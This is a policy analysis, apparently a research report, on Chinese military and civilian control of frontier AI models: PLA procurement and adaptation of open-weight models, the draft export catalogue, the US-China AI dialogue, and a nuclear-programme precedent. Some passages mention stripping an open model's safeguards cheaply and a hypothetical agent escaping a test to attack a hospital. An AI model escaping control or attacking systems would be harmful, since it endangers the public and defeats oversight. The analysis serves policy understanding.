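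A different reason Xi might hesitate is that a model that could plan a war or penetrate government networks could also help someone plot against him, and his accusations against Zhang Youxia imply that he saw disloyalty at the top of the army. The Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is a partial precedent. Beijing has officially purged all four of the force's past commanders, yet Xi has replaced the people and left the missiles with the service. He may treat a decisive model the same way. But a corrupt officer could copy a model's weights onto a hard drive, which gives Xi a stronger reason to keep weights away from officers he doubts than he has with missiles.

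The purges have also reached Xi's military staff. The 16 officers whose expulsion the plenum ratified include two former directors of the CMC General Office, Zhong Shaojun and Fang Yongxiang. The office handles the chairman's business within the armed forces, and Zhong had worked for Xi since his years as a provincial leader. If Xi gave the CMC a decisive model before the 2027 congress, he would have to rely on recent appointees, many still in acting posts, to run it.

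## Does the Chinese military build its own frontier models?

The Chinese military probably does not build its own frontier models. Public records show the PLA buying and adapting models that Chinese companies built, and training some small ones for particular jobs. The records contain no sign of a military institute or defence firm training a general-purpose model near the frontier. Most of this evidence comes from purchase notices, which leave out classified work, so a secret programme remains possible.

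### What the purchase notices show

PLA units advertise many of their contracts openly. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou 2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It counts 1,560 winning organisations and looks more closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts. The table divides those 338 into state-owned firms, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

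| Group | Total value, where published | Average contract | Biggest winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | $242.9 million | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group, 90 contracts |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts |

Nontraditional vendors made up almost three-quarters of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. The old defence suppliers still received most of the money, and 11 of the 15 most frequent winners were state firms or institutes with defence ties. iFlytek Digital is only partly a newcomer. It separated from the speech-technology company iFlytek in 2021, but its new owners included iFlytek executives.

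The sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek reportedly raised in autumn 2026, and they cover technologies ranging from drones to virtual reality. But low prices are weaker evidence against military frontier models than they seem, because DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at only about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments and salaries, and it assumed the chips were already assembled in one place.

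The more serious problem is that the notices exclude classified contracts and those that the PLA offers by invitation or gives to a single supplier. According to McFaul and colleagues, companies bid for small public jobs partly because success can lead to these unpublished contracts. The study is therefore good evidence about who supplies the PLA's ordinary AI, but not about its most sensitive projects.

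A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. A request describes what a unit wants before anyone has won the contract, and these were surprisingly explicit. Units asked for software to forecast social unrest, find ships and submarines, and make or detect deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

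Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. Six months is enough to install a finished model and adapt it to a task, but very little time to assemble a large cluster, train a frontier model and test it. The documents are unclassified. They have since disappeared from the internet, which makes the findings hard for other researchers to check.

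### Tenders that name DeepSeek

DeepSeek's models became popular with the PLA soon after their success in early 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study (Cheung and Lau, 2025), found dozens of purchasing notices over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's purchasing platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of the total.

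Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker from a coal-mining region that builds its machines around Huawei chips and may work on classified projects. A contract like this pays for servers and the work of making the model useful. DeepSeek does not need to take part because it has already published the weights.

Reuters made its own, smaller count of PLA tenders from 2025. In a report that the Taipei Times carried that October, Reuters found a dozen that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. The pattern is the same in both counts, but they are not fully independent because Jamestown gave Reuters its study before publication.

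The military has since widened its choice of models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement records from a joint investigation by two US House committees. In one record, from May 2026, the PLA asked for comments on a project that would run four model families on an internal network: DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Being able to switch among the four would keep the PLA from depending heavily on any one supplier.

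The intended uses range from office work to combat. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives several examples from 2025. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". These requests show what units hoped to buy, and some of the systems may never have worked.

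The article previews a larger CSET study of the PLA's language-model purchases, which was not among the latest publications on CSET's *Reports* page in early October 2026. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models. Other American assessments are consistent with this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists China's seven leading AI developers, all of them companies. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress credited progress on language models to China's "commercial and academic AI sectors", according to DefenseScoop (2025).

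Some Chinese military researchers doubt that DeepSeek is ready for combat. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army academy who consider its R1 model too large for small drones. They also cite evaluations in which DeepSeek models assigned targets too aggressively or gave results that others could not reproduce. The police are trying out the same models for video surveillance and case files, though for now they mostly use them to draft documents.

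### From a public download to a closed network

Suppose the imaginary Shenzhen company publishes its model's weights. A contractor downloads the files to an ordinary computer, checks them for tampering and copies them onto drives. Staff take the drives to a PLA site and load the model onto servers with no internet connection. The contractor may then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on military documents, or leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to an archive it can search. Officers can then ask about secret plans without the developer seeing their questions.

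Chinese records document most of these steps. According to IANS, an October 2024 notice called for installing GLM, the model family from Z.ai (then better known as Zhipu), on a military office network where staff could adapt it. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support development work with Qwen and DeepSeek.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House committee on China, notes that anyone can download an AI model once, then adapt and rename it. The committee was worried about American businesses using Chinese models unknowingly, but military software can also contain a model without disclosing its origin. Counts of tenders that name DeepSeek or Qwen may therefore miss many systems that contain them.

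This route gives the military two of the five powers, but only over its own copy of the model. It keeps a set of the weights, and its commanders decide what that copy does. The developer cannot switch the copy off, refuse a particular task or see how officers use it. The PLA also needs some compute of its own, but far less than training would require.

The military does not get exclusive possession of a model by downloading it, because the Chinese police, other companies and foreign armed forces can all download the same files. An opponent could study its own copy to find inputs that confuse the model. Some of the PLA analysts in Cheung and Lau's study recognise this danger. The military also does not learn how to build the next model by downloading the current one, so its copy would gradually fall behind if companies stopped publishing weights.

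Even so, a free copy of an open-weight model can be very useful to the military. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American AI company tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model and found it could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It was about as capable as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Chinese model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The Cyberspace Force can get this capability without training its own model, as long as companies keep publishing theirs.

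The military may also have more direct contact with developers. The House committees found that people associated with the Cyberspace Force's 1st Bureau, which they understand to work on signals intelligence and cyber espionage, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, according to IANS, but did not describe the conversations. The visitors may have wanted help adapting a model or early access to the next one, but the visits could also have been sales meetings.

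### Models that the military trains itself

Military researchers do train models, but the known examples are small. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, some of which the Jamestown Foundation had collected, for AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Many of the researchers used distillation to produce compact systems that could run locally:

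- Researchers in Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code. They trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work entirely inside military networks.
- The National University of Defence Technology (NUDT) shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video after losing communications.
- The Academy of Military Sciences put a target-recognition model on field hardware for simulated operations at sea.

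The academy's researchers had also worked with civilian universities to adapt a 13-billion-weight version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for intelligence analysis. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025) describes this project and several similar ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many weights as the adapted Llama model. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but nobody would expect a model like the academy's to compete with frontier models.

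Tianji, launched in 2023 by the Xiamen company DataExa, is the closest known thing to a purpose-built military language model. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes versions with 7, 14, 72 and at least 130 billion parameters, the largest of which appears to need only six Huawei chips to run. DataExa lists several CMC departments among its customers. It says a joint operations command centre used Tianji to cut the time between assessing a threat and assessing the damage from an attack to eight seconds.

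That figure comes from a vendor, and Haver warns that developers of such tools have reason to exaggerate. It is also unclear how much of Tianji is DataExa's own work. Alibaba had already published Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights, and Tsinghua University and Zhipu had published one with 130 billion, so DataExa may have adapted those. Either way, Tianji's developer is a private company, and the model's 130-billion-weight version has less than a twentieth as many weights as K3.1 Pro.

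The PLA has people who understand large-scale training. *Training large-scale language models with limited GPU memory* (Tang, Qiao and Yin, 2025) surveys ways of training models that are too big to fit in a chip's memory. Its authors work at an NUDT laboratory for parallel computing, the kind of place that would help with a large training run. But writing a survey doesn't require a computing cluster, so the paper isn't evidence that the laboratory has one.

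The known requests for chips are modest as well. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 to research radar and infrared signatures with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A July 2024 request for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer was probably small too. A core hour usually means one processor core working for an hour, so a single machine with 100 cores could do the work in about 11 years. For comparison, Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, according to FeedBagel's *China trains trillion-parameter AI model on domestic chips, challenging Nvidia's training monopoly*.

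McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they can't tell how much the PLA has in total. Reuters found 35 patent applications from NUDT and seven defence-linked universities that cited Nvidia's A100, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. These don't show the scale of the hardware either, because an application may cite a chip after an experiment on one machine. Many small purchases would make a frontier cluster only if someone brought the chips together and connected them with very fast links.

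A state-owned organisation can run a large training job. In 2024 China Telecom announced that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters (weights) on Chinese chips (Silicon UK, *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*). But China Telecom is on the civilian side of the Party-state, and it is not among the seven leading developers on CNAS's list. This suggests that a defence conglomerate with enough chips could train a very large model and still fall well short of the best companies.

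### Could there be a secret programme?

The main objection to this evidence is that the PLA would never advertise a secret frontier programme on a public website. A classified project could buy its chips through a front company and recruit by invitation. The public notices would look much the same whether or not such a project existed, so its absence from them is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

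Evidence that the Chinese military is building its own frontier models would have to come from the people and physical resources that the work requires. No public report appears to have found a large military training cluster, but each likely sign of such a project also has an innocent explanation.

| Resource | Possible sign of a secret programme | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tens of thousands leave the market without a known buyer | Smuggling, stockpiling or poor sales data |
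| Power | A new substation and heavy cooling equipment at a military site | An ordinary data centre or a weapons laboratory |
| Staff | Experienced model builders leave companies and stop publishing | A start-up in its quiet early months |

The power supply of a new site would be hard to hide. If each chip needs about a kilowatt, including cooling and networking, 50,000 chips draw roughly 50 megawatts, and the equipment that supplies it is visible in satellite images. A project that used part of a telecom operator's data centre would be much harder to spot. Chip tracking would help only in part, because the location-verification methods that CSET assessed in September 2026 are meant to enforce American export controls and would reveal little about a cluster of Huawei chips.

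Staff movements are probably the best clue to whether the military is secretly building a frontier model, because the departure of many experienced model builders would be hard to hide. A secret team could train young engineers instead, but it would repeat mistakes that DeepSeek and Moonshot have already made. The purges would make the work harder, since the officers in charge would have to protect an expensive long-term project while their superiors were being removed.

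The PLA's motive is harder to judge. Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026), whereas the Jamestown Foundation considers it a top priority for them. Even generals who wanted AGI would have to justify spending billions on a model when companies release good ones for free. Their best justification is probably secrecy, since the PLA would not want to give a private company state secrets to use as training data. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, whose work Haver summarises, list the difficulty of training on such data among the obstacles to a specialised intelligence model.

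The PLA could solve that problem without training a model from scratch. A military laboratory could take Kimi K3.1 Pro and continue its training on secret material, or train it through thousands of hacking attempts on a closed cyber range. This might take hundreds or a few thousand chips, few enough to fit inside an existing supercomputing centre. Public evidence doesn't rule out such a project, and the PLA's habit of adapting smaller models makes it fairly likely that someone is trying. The resulting system could beat every public model at one military task, but the laboratory would still depend on Moonshot or one of its rivals for its next base model.

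## Who acted when Beijing began to treat AI models as national assets?

Civilian ministries took the main steps. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered the American company Meta to give up a Chinese-founded AI start-up that it had already bought. MOFCOM spent the early summer asking leading developers about limits on foreign access to their models, and in October it proposed export controls together with MOST. Public accounts of these events don't mention the CMC, although the events affect the PLA because it adapts the models that companies publish.

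| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Order to Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus | NDRC | National security review of foreign investment |
| Early June | Tighter rules on overseas deals | "Authorities", otherwise unnamed | New rules on overseas investment |
| June to early July | Meetings about foreign access to top models | MOFCOM, with NDRC officials present | None yet, only consultation |
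| By early July | Wider travel curbs on AI staff at private firms | Unclear | Unclear |
| 16 October | Draft export catalogue and a registration rule | MOFCOM and MOST | Foreign trade law and the technology export regulations |

### The Manus order

The NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Manus, which makes an AI agent, had moved abroad before Meta bought it for $2 billion. Hogue-Spears describes the NDRC's order as reversing a completed deal under national-security review.

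China's 2020 Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment allow such a reversal. They cover purchases that give a foreigner control of a company with key technology, and they place the review office inside the NDRC, which leads the work with MOFCOM. If a harmful deal has already gone through, the reviewers can make the buyer sell what it bought and restore the earlier position. The NDRC's role in these reviews let it give Meta orders, which its unpublicised job of coordinating AI policy would not have allowed.

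Of the five powers, the NDRC's order was probably meant to protect the power to build, and it had little to do with model weights. Manus became known for an agent that ran on other companies' models, so Meta was mainly buying a product and the people who had built it.

It's hard to tell how much pressure Beijing can put on a company that has left China. Founders and staff may still have homes, relatives or assets there, which gives an order some force even when the company is based elsewhere. The authorities also used export-control law as a threat. Three people told Reuters that China had opened investigations in 2026 into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken it.

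However, the investment review that the NDRC used against Meta applies only when there is a foreign investor. Moonshot could post a model's weights for anyone in the world without selling shares, and the review would not cover it. To limit the spread of models, Beijing needed a rule on exports, which MOFCOM oversees.

### A summer of meetings

MOFCOM led a series of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others in the month before Reuters revealed them on 7 July. NDRC officials attended the meetings, which covered whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released.

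The Straits Times attributes each proposal to a small number of anonymous sources:

- Two said the officials discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones.
- One said they talked about making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.
- The same source said they raised new restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

Two of the sources said that any limits might apply only to future models. Neither the ministries nor the three companies answered Reuters' questions. According to a second press account, summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, MOFCOM also consulted chipmakers. Its officials wanted to know how to stop Western companies from acquiring China's leading start-ups, and discussed limiting transfers of important training data.

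US restrictions on AI models were part of the background. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Hogue-Spears. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. These officials had also just seen Washington treat access to a finished model as an export, an approach previously applied mostly to chips.

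At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers for open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers of basic tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be withheld from public release or available only inside China. The experts had no power to make rules, and the October draft was milder than their top tier.

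In early June the authorities also issued new rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. The Straits Times reported that China had expanded its travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. These curbs could matter more in the long run than any rule about files, because the ability to build AI models depends on people. They are also the least documented of these measures. It isn't clear which body decides who may travel, or whether the limits are written down.

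### The October catalogue

Since 2001, China has had a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. MOFCOM and MOST maintain it under the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's regulations on technology imports and exports. According to a July 2025 MOFCOM statement, exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may freely export technologies outside the catalogue, although they must register the contract.

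The catalogue has affected AI companies before. A revision in August 2020 added the technology that recommends content to individual users, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The July 2025 revision added only one entry, on making battery cathodes, while removing three and changing one.

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed 40 additions. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Of the 40, exports of 14 would be prohibited and exports of 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Neither outlet gives the split for AI alone, but press coverage makes the main categories clear.

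| Treatment in the draft | AI technologies |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data; agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work |
| Restricted | Large models with 2 trillion parameters (weights) or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities; design of stacked AI chips and flash memory; AI information processing; voiceprint recognition |
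| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers; use of a model through an online service |

*China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News, gives the threshold as 2 trillion parameters. The draft names no models, but according to the report, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed it. A company could stay below the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which may be why the ministries added the capability test. That test will be harder to apply. Chinese models trail American ones, so few would count as world-leading in anything if officials read the wording strictly.

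If a developer trained a special version of its model on secret data from a ministry, that version could never legally leave China under the ban on models trained with sensitive national data. It is less clear whether the ban would also cover the ordinary version that the developer started from.

Foreign customers often use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send questions to the model on the developer's machines. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes APIs, websites, apps and online software, but covers the deployment abroad of a model that contains restricted technology. The ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas.

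This distinction makes commercial sense because DeepSeek and Alibaba can keep earning money from foreigners without handing over their weights. As drafted, however, the controls would do more to keep technology in China than to stop its misuse. MOFCOM justified them partly by the danger that AI could write and modify malicious software, but a criminal abroad could still request such software through an API. The developer might notice and refuse, though the export rules would not require it to check.

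Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country. It is hard to describe as routine, because it has 40 additions and the revision a year earlier had one. When China added battery technology in 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation with commentary, interpreted the step as a show of confidence that China led the world in that field. China does not have the same lead in large models, so security and bargaining with Washington probably played a larger part this time.

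A requirement for exporters to register certain transfers of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately, on 16 October, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) also reports. The rest was a proposal, open for comment until 15 November. The two ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

### Releasing a successor to Kimi K3

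Suppose Moonshot finishes K4, a model with 3 trillion weights, in early 2027, and the final catalogue matches the draft. Moonshot trained K4 on public text and code, so the ban on sensitive national data doesn't apply. But K4 is over the threshold and therefore restricted. What Moonshot needs then depends on how it wants to offer the model.

| What Moonshot wants to do | Likely requirement |
|---|---|
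| Open a K4 chatbot to the public in China | Domestic filing with the CAC, no export licence |
| Sell API access to a German company | No export licence |
| Install K4 on the German company's servers | Export licence |
| Run K4 in its own computing centre abroad | Export licence by a simpler procedure |
| Post the weights for anyone to download | Probably an export licence by a simpler procedure |
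| Send someone a copy after the weights are public | No export licence |

The fifth row is difficult because the draft exempts technology that is already public, and posting the weights would make K4 public. If the exemption covered the act of posting, any developer could escape the controls by publishing its model, and the threshold would barely constrain open-weight companies. But the promise of simpler licences for open-source exports suggests that posting isn't exempt, since exempt exports wouldn't need a licence. The more natural reading is that the first release needs permission and later copies don't, though the ministries could still decide otherwise in the final text.

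The ordinary export licensing process would suit an open release badly. Under the technology export regulations, an exporter first applies for approval in principle. MOFCOM reviews the trade side and MOST the technical side, and they have 30 working days to decide. The exporter may negotiate seriously with the foreign buyer only after getting this approval. After signing a contract, the exporter applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days. An open release has no buyer or contract, and the ministries can't review who will use the technology because anyone can download it.

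The two waits total nine weeks, so the ordinary procedure could take up a third of Moonshot's six-month release cycle. That delay would hurt Moonshot, whose appeal depends on its models being nearly as good as American ones and much cheaper. It would also give officials time to have K4 tested, which the CAC's filing does not provide for if Moonshot releases only the weights.

The official announcement of the July 2025 catalogue puts dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, under a separate export-control system. A December 2025 guide from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, compares the two systems' licences. If K4 proved very good at breaking into networks, officials could argue that it belonged on the dual-use list.

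Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is well over the proposed line and would fall under the draft. The company posted the model's weights 19 days after the registration rule began. Nothing public shows whether Moonshot registered the release, or whether the ministry considers posting weights a transfer that needs registration. Officials don't seem to have stopped it. Registration alone gives them no formal right to refuse a release, but it would give them advance warning and a chance to contact the company informally.

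If the two ministries finalise the draft, they will gain some of the power to permit release, which the CAC has mostly exercised until now. The CAC would decide whether Moonshot could offer K4 to the Chinese public, while MOFCOM and MOST would decide whether it could send the weights abroad. The ministries would also influence who keeps the weights, because weights that Moonshot cannot publish stay with Moonshot. Their power would cover only exports, so it would not apply if Moonshot kept K4 in Beijing and gave a copy to a Chinese state laboratory.

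### Who speaks for China in Washington?

He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs the office of the Party's economic commission, leads China's side in the AI talks with the United States. On 20 September 2026 he met Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, in New York for a round of trade negotiations. Four days later Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quoted a Commerce Ministry spokesman as saying the two sides had held their first AI dialogue there, under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The state broadcaster CCTV identified He and Bessent as the two sides' leads.

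The leaders confirmed the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

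At the 2024 dialogue, China sent officials from the foreign ministry and the bodies that regulate and fund AI. In 2026 it gave the subject to He, its chief trade negotiator, which suggests something about its priorities. He has a working relationship with Bessent and direct access to the top leadership, but his field is economics. AI is now also discussed in the same talks as tariffs, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. A dispute over soybeans or chips could easily interrupt discussion of loss of control.

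The United States proposed the incident channel. Bessent said in New York that it would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports researchers' reactions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the channel could become the first US-China mechanism for managing AI crises, and that the two sides could build it without trusting each other first. He wanted it to include designated contacts, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two governments would use it effectively. The history of earlier hotlines gives his doubt some support. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

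In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the U.S.-China alert channel or what would follow an alert. On the Chinese side, MOFCOM has the contacts with Washington but little technical knowledge of models. CNCERT, the CAC's cyber incident centre, looks like a better technical choice.

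Whoever gets the job will depend on others for information. If a Moonshot agent escaped from a test and attacked an American hospital, the company would probably know first and might not have to report it. Harjani calls the lack of private-sector involvement a gap in the plan. If the agent belonged to the Cyberspace Force, a civilian office might never learn about it, or might have orders not to disclose it.

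The November round is harder to trace. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met for an hour on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for joint work on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

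No account of a separate meeting between the AI negotiators seems to have appeared by early December. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Officials may have met without announcing it, counted the summit as that round of dialogue, or missed the date. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

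### Where were the generals?

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's reported remarks were more general, about keeping AI under human control, so the two governments may understand the agreement differently.

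Even this military promise came from two politicians, and a finance minister explained it to the press. The two countries' armed forces have their own contacts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September that military talks would also continue, but nothing public connects those talks with the AI channel. Xi is the only person on the Chinese side known to have dealt with both.

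The military's absence from the rest of the record is fairly good evidence that the CMC had not taken control of release and export. Officials had to decide which foreigners could buy a company, which models needed a licence and who would negotiate with Washington. Whenever the lead body is publicly known, it was a civilian one using an ordinary civilian power. If the CMC had wanted to take over the release of frontier models, 2026 would have been a good time to show it, and a joint notice with the State Council would have been the usual way.

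These events are much weaker evidence about who would order a model's use, since Xi could leave every export decision to civilians and still give the finished model to the Cyberspace Force. The PLA would have been missing from most of them whatever Beijing planned to do with a decisive model, because armies don't normally review acquisitions such as Meta's or debate API access. Any advice that generals gave on the catalogue would probably be secret. MOFCOM may well have asked the defence side what to include, for example, before agents serving national defence were put on the prohibited list.

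The choice of law also helps explain the military's absence. MOFCOM and MOST run the technology catalogue by themselves, whereas the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers dual-use and military goods, gives duties to departments of both the State Council and the CMC. If Beijing moved the most capable models from the catalogue to that system, the military would have a firmer legal basis for taking part. It would not be in charge, because MOFCOM would still handle ordinary dual-use licences, but the move would be a better sign of military interest than anything published in 2026.

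The PLA may come to care about the catalogue because licensing could lead Moonshot and its rivals to publish fewer weights. Military units would then lose some of the free models they now download and adapt, and would have to ask the developers for copies. The catalogue could give a developer a reason to refuse a foreign customer, but not to refuse the PLA.

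## Who built and who held China's nuclear weapons?

A civilian ministry built China's first atomic bombs, and the armed forces now hold the country's nuclear weapons under the CMC's orders. A Party committee chaired by the premier connected the ministry and the military, and could instruct both ministers and generals. This is the best-documented case of a decisive Chinese technology passing from its builders to the people who would use it. John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) is the standard account, and official histories and Party documents add detail. The official histories emphasize patriotic sacrifice, so they are more reliable on who did what than on the program's failures.

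### The ministry and the marshal

The Party leadership decided to develop atomic energy on 15 January 1955 and the next year created a ministry for the industry, which was renamed the Second Ministry of Machine Building in 1958. Moscow had promised China a prototype bomb and technical data but withdrew the offer in June 1959 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960. Shen and Xia conclude in *Between Aid and Restriction* that Soviet help had already given China a comprehensive nuclear industry, so losing that help was a serious setback but came too late to stop the programme.

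The Second Ministry controlled most of the steps from mining uranium to exploding a bomb. *Selections From 'China Today'* (Foreign Broadcast Information Service, 1988), a US government translation of an official Chinese history, describes the ministry's uranium enrichment plant in Lanzhou, its weapons institute in Beijing and its research base more than 3,000 metres up on the Qinghai plateau. The Lanzhou plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964. *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025) reports that the ministry also drew on the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where more than 30 institutes worked on over 300 supporting projects.

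The military had its own organisation for weapons research, the National Defence Science and Technology Commission, founded in 1958 under Marshal Nie Rongzhen. It mostly coordinated work done by others. In 1961 Nie told the Second Ministry, the academy and the defence ministry's missile designers to work together, and his commission set up joint groups to make sure they did. Before the hydrogen bomb test of 1967, the commission brought together air force staff, aircraft makers, bomb designers and the test site to work out whether the bomber and its crew would survive the blast.

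### Zhou Enlai's committee

In July 1961 the Central Committee ordered the country to concentrate on atomic energy. According to the Wilson Center's translation, the decision went to the Military Commission, the planners, the ministries and even the trade union federation. One Party document could therefore bind both the army and the government, but someone still had to settle the daily conflicts over engineers, steel and railway wagons.

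In 1962 the Second Ministry proposed to test a bomb in 1964. Mao Zedong approved the plan, and the Politburo created the 15-member Central Special Committee, chaired by Premier Zhou Enlai, to carry it out. Chen lists the other members as seven vice premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. Among the vice premiers, Nie and He Long were also marshals and vice-chairmen of the CMC, and Luo Ruiqing was chief of the general staff. Other members ran the ministries for metallurgy, chemicals and machinery.

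The committee could reassign people, materials and money. At the end of 1962, for example, the Qinghai base still needed 100,000 square metres of buildings. The deputy director of the committee's office called in five civilian ministries and the army's engineering and railway corps, and each took a share of the construction. None of the ministries could have ordered an army corps to do so. The committee also approved the transfer of more than 100 engineers and technical staff to the weapons institute.

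The first test shows who took which decisions. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from M. Taylor Fravel's book *Active Defense*, describes the chain of command:

- In April 1964 the committee put a general, Zhang Aiping, in charge of preparations. He reported directly to Zhou, who had a special telephone line to the test site.
- In September the committee debated whether to test in October or the following spring. Zhou took both options to Mao and Liu Shaoqi, the head of state.
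- Mao chose the earlier date, reasoning that the bomb would scare people anyway.
- Zhou limited advance knowledge of the timing to eight leaders, including the CMC's two vice-chairmen.

Zhou (1964) wrote to Mao and other leaders on 11 October that the test could take place between the 15th and the 20th, depending on the weather. The bomb exploded on the 16th.

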